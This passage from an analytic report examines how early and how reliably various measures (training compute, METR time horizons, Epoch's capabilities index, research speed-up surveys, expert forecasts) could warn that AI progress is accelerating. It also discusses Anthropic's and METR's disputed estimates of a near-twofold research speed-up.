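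Cotra finds it striking that her figure of 10 is so close to the 12 that Anthropic staff report. The agreement is weak support, because people are bad at estimating their own gains, as METR found in its developer trial. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

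In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the company's earlier survey of its own staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR further objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

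Counting output doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the company's eightfold rise in code per day almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must still have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, a factor of two explains an overall speed-up of only 1.2 or 1.3, so METR's attribution also requires gains in planning experiments and interpreting results.

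### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

Anthropic told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

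METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Measurements this imprecise can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's complaint is still fair, because "less than two" suggested a comfortable margin, when "about two" would have told readers how close the company was.

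By November, Cotra thought Anthropic had passed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her case is good if Anthropic's pace is compared with its own past pace and it only has to be plausible that AI contributed, but weaker if the comparison is with the pace expected without AI. The answer then depends on how much of the speedup is due to AI, which is disputed.

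Anthropic's own announcement on November 10 relied on future models, which let it avoid the question of whether current ones had crossed the threshold. That is a sensible way to use a threshold when evidence arrives late, and the company has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's assessment. The company hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

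The AECI also consists mainly of benchmarks with checkable answers, and METR is unsure how far its results carry over to broader abilities. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's results on staff assignments. This doesn't contradict the AECI result, since it comes from a different company, but nobody has published a comparable series for Anthropic.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether a speed-up of this kind will grow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort even when compute for experiments is scarce, and the extra effort must produce better models. If AI caused most of the acceleration, the first link is much stronger than he had thought. The second can't be very weak either, because progress sped up without faster growth in compute, though a compute shortage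 could still slow progress later.

A sceptic who gives the credit to reinforcement learning has to revise the third link, because the same effort must now produce more progress. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Even if it doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

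## How early and how reliably each measure gives warning

An accurate measure can still come too late to help, so an indicator meant to warn people needs to be judged on its timing as well as what its numbers mean.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability or the pace of progress doubling. A false alarm goes off when no such event is under way. A missed alarm is an event that arrives with no alarm, or with one that leaves too little time to act. Part of the lead time goes on measuring and responding:

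time to spare = lead time − time to measure − time to respond

Suppose a signal appears 20 weeks before a model becomes dangerous, evaluators need 2 weeks to test it, and the developer needs 12 weeks to build safeguards. That leaves 6 weeks to spare. If the evaluators want another 13 weeks of data to be sure, the safeguards arrive 7 weeks late.

One good test can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Showing that AI progress has accelerated takes longer, because an acceleration is a change in slope and estimating a slope requires results from several models.

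### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested the method behind the ECI on a simulated AI industry, where they knew when progress sped up. In their example, capability rises at its real historical pace until the start of 2027, then speeds up by a chosen factor. The industry releases about 60 models a year, and each model gets noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They discarded scores near 0% or 100%, estimated each model's capability from the rest, and fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimates. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steeper than the slope before it by more than a set factor.

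When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations hardly any sooner. Noise had a much larger effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level.

The method also raised false alarms, detecting an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories with a constant pace. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught 90% of them, 100 periods would produce 9 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose what to investigate, and want other evidence before anyone treats an alarm as proof.

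The ECI's current trend line suggests that detection would be slower on real data. According to Epoch AI, the next record-setting model should fall within about 5 or 6 points of the trend nine times out of ten. If the frontier's pace doubled tomorrow, from 14 points a year to 28, it would take about five months for a typical new record to land above that range. Even with no change in pace, each record has a 5% chance of landing above it. With about seven records a year, the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is about 30% if the errors are independent.

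### What the measures showed in September 2024

The arrival of reasoning models lets us test the measures on real events. The table combines the ECI scores with training compute and time horizons from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses METR's first task suite.

| OpenAI model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 minutes | 126.2 |
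| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 minutes | 127.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | No estimate | 22 minutes | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No estimate | 39 minutes | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | No estimate | 91 minutes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 minutes | 150.0 |

Training compute gave no warning. Epoch AI has no estimate for the three models that mattered most, and it inferred GPT-4 Turbo's figure from benchmark scores, so that figure can't be used to check how capability depends on compute. The available estimates would have misled people. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model from November 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but had a horizon of 54 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4 would have exceeded a warning threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Kimi would have fallen below it. Part of the difference comes from computation after training.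 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

The time horizon of OpenAI's models barely moved for a year and then tripled in five months, though the uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview still overlapped slightly. This measure first gave warning in March 2025, about six months after o1-preview, when METR published the method. METR noted then that progress may have accelerated during 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

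The ECI didn't exist yet either, but scores calculated later show when it could have detected a jump. When OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1-preview, the trend for models without reasoning predicted a score of 132.6, with an upper limit of 137.7. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was high but within range. o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, above the upper limit of about 139. The ECI could therefore have detected a jump about three months after the first reasoning models came out, although this estimate benefits from hindsight because the trend and the scores use data from after that date.

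The steeper slope took much longer to show. By April 2025, the frontier had gained 2.3 points more since o1 than the old slope would have given it, which is about the margin of error of a single score. By December 2025 the excess was about 6 points, so the slope became clear roughly a year after the jump. The published estimates of its size still differ:

| Data | Start of the faster trend | Speed-up |
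|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, METR's 2025 paper | 2024 | About 1.75 times |
| 38 linked benchmarks, 2025 | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| ECI, to December 2025 | April 2024 | 1.85 times (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1) |
| Time horizons, in the same analysis | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| ECI, horizons and a mathematics index, April 2026 | Arrival of reasoning models | 2 to 3 times, after a one-off jump |
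| ECI, September 2026 | September 2024 | About 2.3 times |

Ho and colleagues set their detector to go off at 2. On its one real test, it reached 1.95 and so missed an acceleration that nearly every later analysis has confirmed.

The April 2024 date is also odd because it falls five months before the first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle about time horizons, and points out that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster line. For the ECI, the shape of the fitted curve explains much of the early date. The April 2024 estimates come from fitting two lines that have to meet, so the fit can show a sudden jump only by starting the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart in September 2024. If they are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024,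 seven months before the first reasoning model.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it excludes September 2024. The interval allows for noisy data, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight shapes by how well each predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. Even 19 months after September 2024, it was therefore unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

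### Trying to call an acceleration as it happens

In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview marked a new break in the trend. Anthropic's own index showed a jump, but outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's scale. The revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times, up from 4.7 times in 2025, but much of that came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

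Todd also looked at the rental price of AI chips. If AI workers become more valuable faster than companies can build chips, rents should rise. Rents had historically fallen by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. Rental price is a useful extra indicator because nobody can raise it by training a model for a test. But a popular coding product or a chip shortage with some other cause would also push rents up.

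Todd thought the most likely explanation for Mythos was luck or an unusually large training run, and he did not conclude from one data point that progress had accelerated. About half a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. His caution was reasonable because such alarms are often false, but anyone who waited for confirmation lost those months of warning.

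The public ECI still showed no new break in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, when Epoch AI's trend line was at 165.8. An acceleration at one company may not move the industry's frontier until that company pulls clearly ahead of the others.

### What expert forecasts add

Experts can warn of events years ahead, which no measurement of existing models can do. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 shows how such warnings fail. She published it on the blog Planned Obsolescence on January 14, when the best model had a horizon of just under 5 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few because recent progress looked faster.

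Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks later, reached only half of her figure for December, but that already accounted for more than half of the doublings she expected for the whole year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She was impressed that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and that agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

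Another of her January forecasts held up well. She predicted an ECI of 169 by extending the trend from 154, and Epoch AI's line now points to about 170 at the end of December. She did well on one measure and badly on another on the same day, so an expert's track record on one indicator doesn't carry over to the next. Her forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions, with too much progress on most benchmarks and too little revenue. She expected $17 billion annualised against an actual $30.5 billion, though part of that miss may come from a low starting figure.

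Experts also base their forecasts partly on published measures such as METR's time horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was METR's switch to a new task suite, which had shortened the measured doubling time without any change in the models. Counting the rise in the time horizon and the revised forecasts as two separate warnings would therefore count part of the evidence twice.

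Opinion is more useful when it draws on something the charts leave out. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on easily checked software tasks seem to be about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, while its author had expected them to be 4 times longer. Cotra gave a reason why the horizon might soon rise faster than any extrapolation. Teams of people routinely divide year-long projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents can do the same, an agent that reliably finishes an 80-hour task might make progress on a project of almost any length.

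Arguments of this kind can also raise false alarms. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) recalls hopes that training models to reason would also make them able to work independently. That mostly didn't happen until developers trained for it directly. An expert's reasons are therefore worth recording along with the date, so people can see which ones failed. The scenario project AI 2027 has done part of this, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) scores the project's first year of predictions.

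### What is missing from the public record

Better statistics can't make up for data that nobody has published. In a single-author preprint, Costa audited the public record as it stood on August 12, 2026, using 62 selected AI systems. He had set out to forecast capability from training compute and found that the data wouldn't support it:

| Systems | Compute estimate | METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
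| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. The gaps aren't random, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose. An analyst who drops these systems is left with eight older closed ones and can say very little about the frontier.

The zero for open-weight systems somewhat overstates the problem, because Costa used METR's newer suite. Epoch AI's table pairs compute estimates with time horizons from the old suite for several open models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, but those pairings did not carry over when the suite changed.

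Most of the evidence also comes from one source. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative events in Costa's record, which include benchmark results and field experiments. Costa squared each source's share and added the squares to get 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as one with two equally large sources, although it names 16. A flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the record. Costa chose the sample, and one with more benchmarks would look less concentrated.

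Third, Costa estimates that evaluators would need between 23 and 31 systems with scores on both versions of a test to have an 80% chance of noticing that the new version stretches the gaps between models by 10%. He found only seven such systems for METR's suites and six for MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

He proposes that evaluators plan the overlap before they retire a test. They would choose a panel of systems from several developers, spread across the whole range of scores, and run all of them on both the old and new versions. They could also keep a set of the old tasks in the new version. The panel should include open-weight models, since anyone can rerun those years later and their training compute is usually known.

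Evaluators can link the two versions with fewer systems if they choose ones whose scores are widely spread, because the link's precision depends on the spread of the scores as well as their number. By Costa's formula, doubling the spread would cut the number of systems needed from 31 to about 10. But systems at the far ends score close to 0% or 100% on one of the versions, where scores barely distinguish one system from another, so evaluators have to build the link while both versions can still tell the systems apart. For a software benchmark that costs $350 to $500 per agent, even 31 systems would cost only $11,000 to $16,000. A test with budgets of many millions of tokens per task would cost far more.

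### The measures compared

In this table, an asterisk marks an entry that people could reasonably dispute.

| Measure | Comparability when methods change | Lead time | Cost | Public availability | Ease of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poor | Weeks to months before a model exists | Low | Poor for closed models | Moderate, through distillation or split runs |
| Success at stated token budgets | Good in a fixed scaffold* | Days to weeks after a model exists | High | Rare | Moderate |
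| Time horizon | Good within one task suite, fair across suites* | Weeks after a model exists, if evaluators have capacity | High | Good, with gaps | Moderate |
| Linked index | Fair* | One strong model for a jump, many months for a new slope | Low, if others run the tests | Good | Moderate* |
| Comparison with experts | Good with the same people and conditions | Weeks to months after a model exists | High | Mixed | Moderate |
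| Tests made from paid work | Good with the same set-up | Before sale, with early access* | High | Good | Low with human graders |
| Revenue and employment | Poor | Usually after the event | Low | Fair | High, through prices and supply |
| Measured research speed-up | Fair | Possibly before any dangerous model* | Very high | Poor | High |
| Expert forecasts | Poor | Years* | Low | Good | High |

The "good" rating for success at a stated budget is justified only if a fixed scaffold is fair to both old and new models, and CORE-Bench showed that it may not be. Only evaluators who run several scaffolds can defend the rating.

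The unit used for time horizons remains comparable across a change of method better than the estimates do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the mistake METR corrected in March had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. An error of that kind bends the trend upwards and looks just like an acceleration. The lead time is also uncertain, because METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

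The linked index could deserve a higher rating than "fair". When Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random in 100 trials, the yearly rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to their main estimate of 0.55. But random removal can't correct the problem with benchmark selection described in *General capability*, because that problem would affect the whole pool.

There is also disagreement about how easily developers can inflate the index. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't. Models performed 0.12 units better on the reported ones, equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress, but the difference could have been chance. This result is reassuring about selective reporting, but the comparison wouldn't reveal training that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without making models more useful.

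Tests made from paid work earn "before sale" only if developers give evaluators early access.

Measured research speed-up would give the most valuable lead time of any measure in the table if research speeds up before dangerous models appear. But so far, people have measured the speed-up only months after it began.

Expert forecasts are rated as giving "years" of warning only because experts make them years ahead. Cotra's horizon forecast held up for less than two months. But expert forecasts are the only measure here that can cover an event with no trend to extrapolate, such as the full automation of AI research, which she gave a 10% chance for 2026.

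### Joining two alarms

No measure in the table gives warning both early and reliably, but two that fail for different reasons can be used to check each other. A linked index is quick and cheap, but it can go wrong when developers train for popular benchmarks or when a new test is added to the scale. A fixed set of freelance projects graded by humans doesn't depend on linking tests and is harder to train for, but it is slow, and its scores barely change while models fail nearly every project.

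In the simulation, the index raised a false alarm in 38% of quiet periods. This example uses that rate and assumes that the index catches 90% of real accelerations, while the projects catch 80% and raise a false alarm in 20% of quiet periods. It also assumes that the errors of the two measures are independent and that one period in ten contains a real acceleration.

| Rule | Accelerations caught | Quiet periods with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
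|---|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 90% | 38% | 21% |
| Projects alone | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Either one | 98% | 50% | 18% |
| Both | 72% | 8% | 51% |

Requiring both measures to signal an acceleration cuts false alarms to a fifth of the index's rate, but it misses more than a quarter of real accelerations. A regulator or developer can get some of the benefit of each rule by acting in stages. An alarm from either measure would lead to closer scrutiny, such as running old and new models on the same projects with the same budget. Costly steps, such as delaying a release, would wait until both measures agreed. A direct finding that a model has a dangerous ability doesn't depend on a trend, so acting on it should not require a second measure.

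Combining the two measures helps less if they tend to give false alarms together. If new training raised scores on both without making models more useful, so that the projects confirmed 60% of the index's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate would rise from 8% to 23%. Only about a quarter of the alarms would be real, hardly better than with the index alone. The ECI and METR's time horizon would therefore make a poor pair, since the ECI now includes the time horizon.

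Models would also keep improving while developers waited for the slower measure. If the pace of progress had doubled and the projects took two months longer than the index to show it, models would gain almost 5 ECI points in those two months, as much as they used to gain in four. Developers would therefore need to start preparing safeguards at the first alarm, even though most first alarms would be false.
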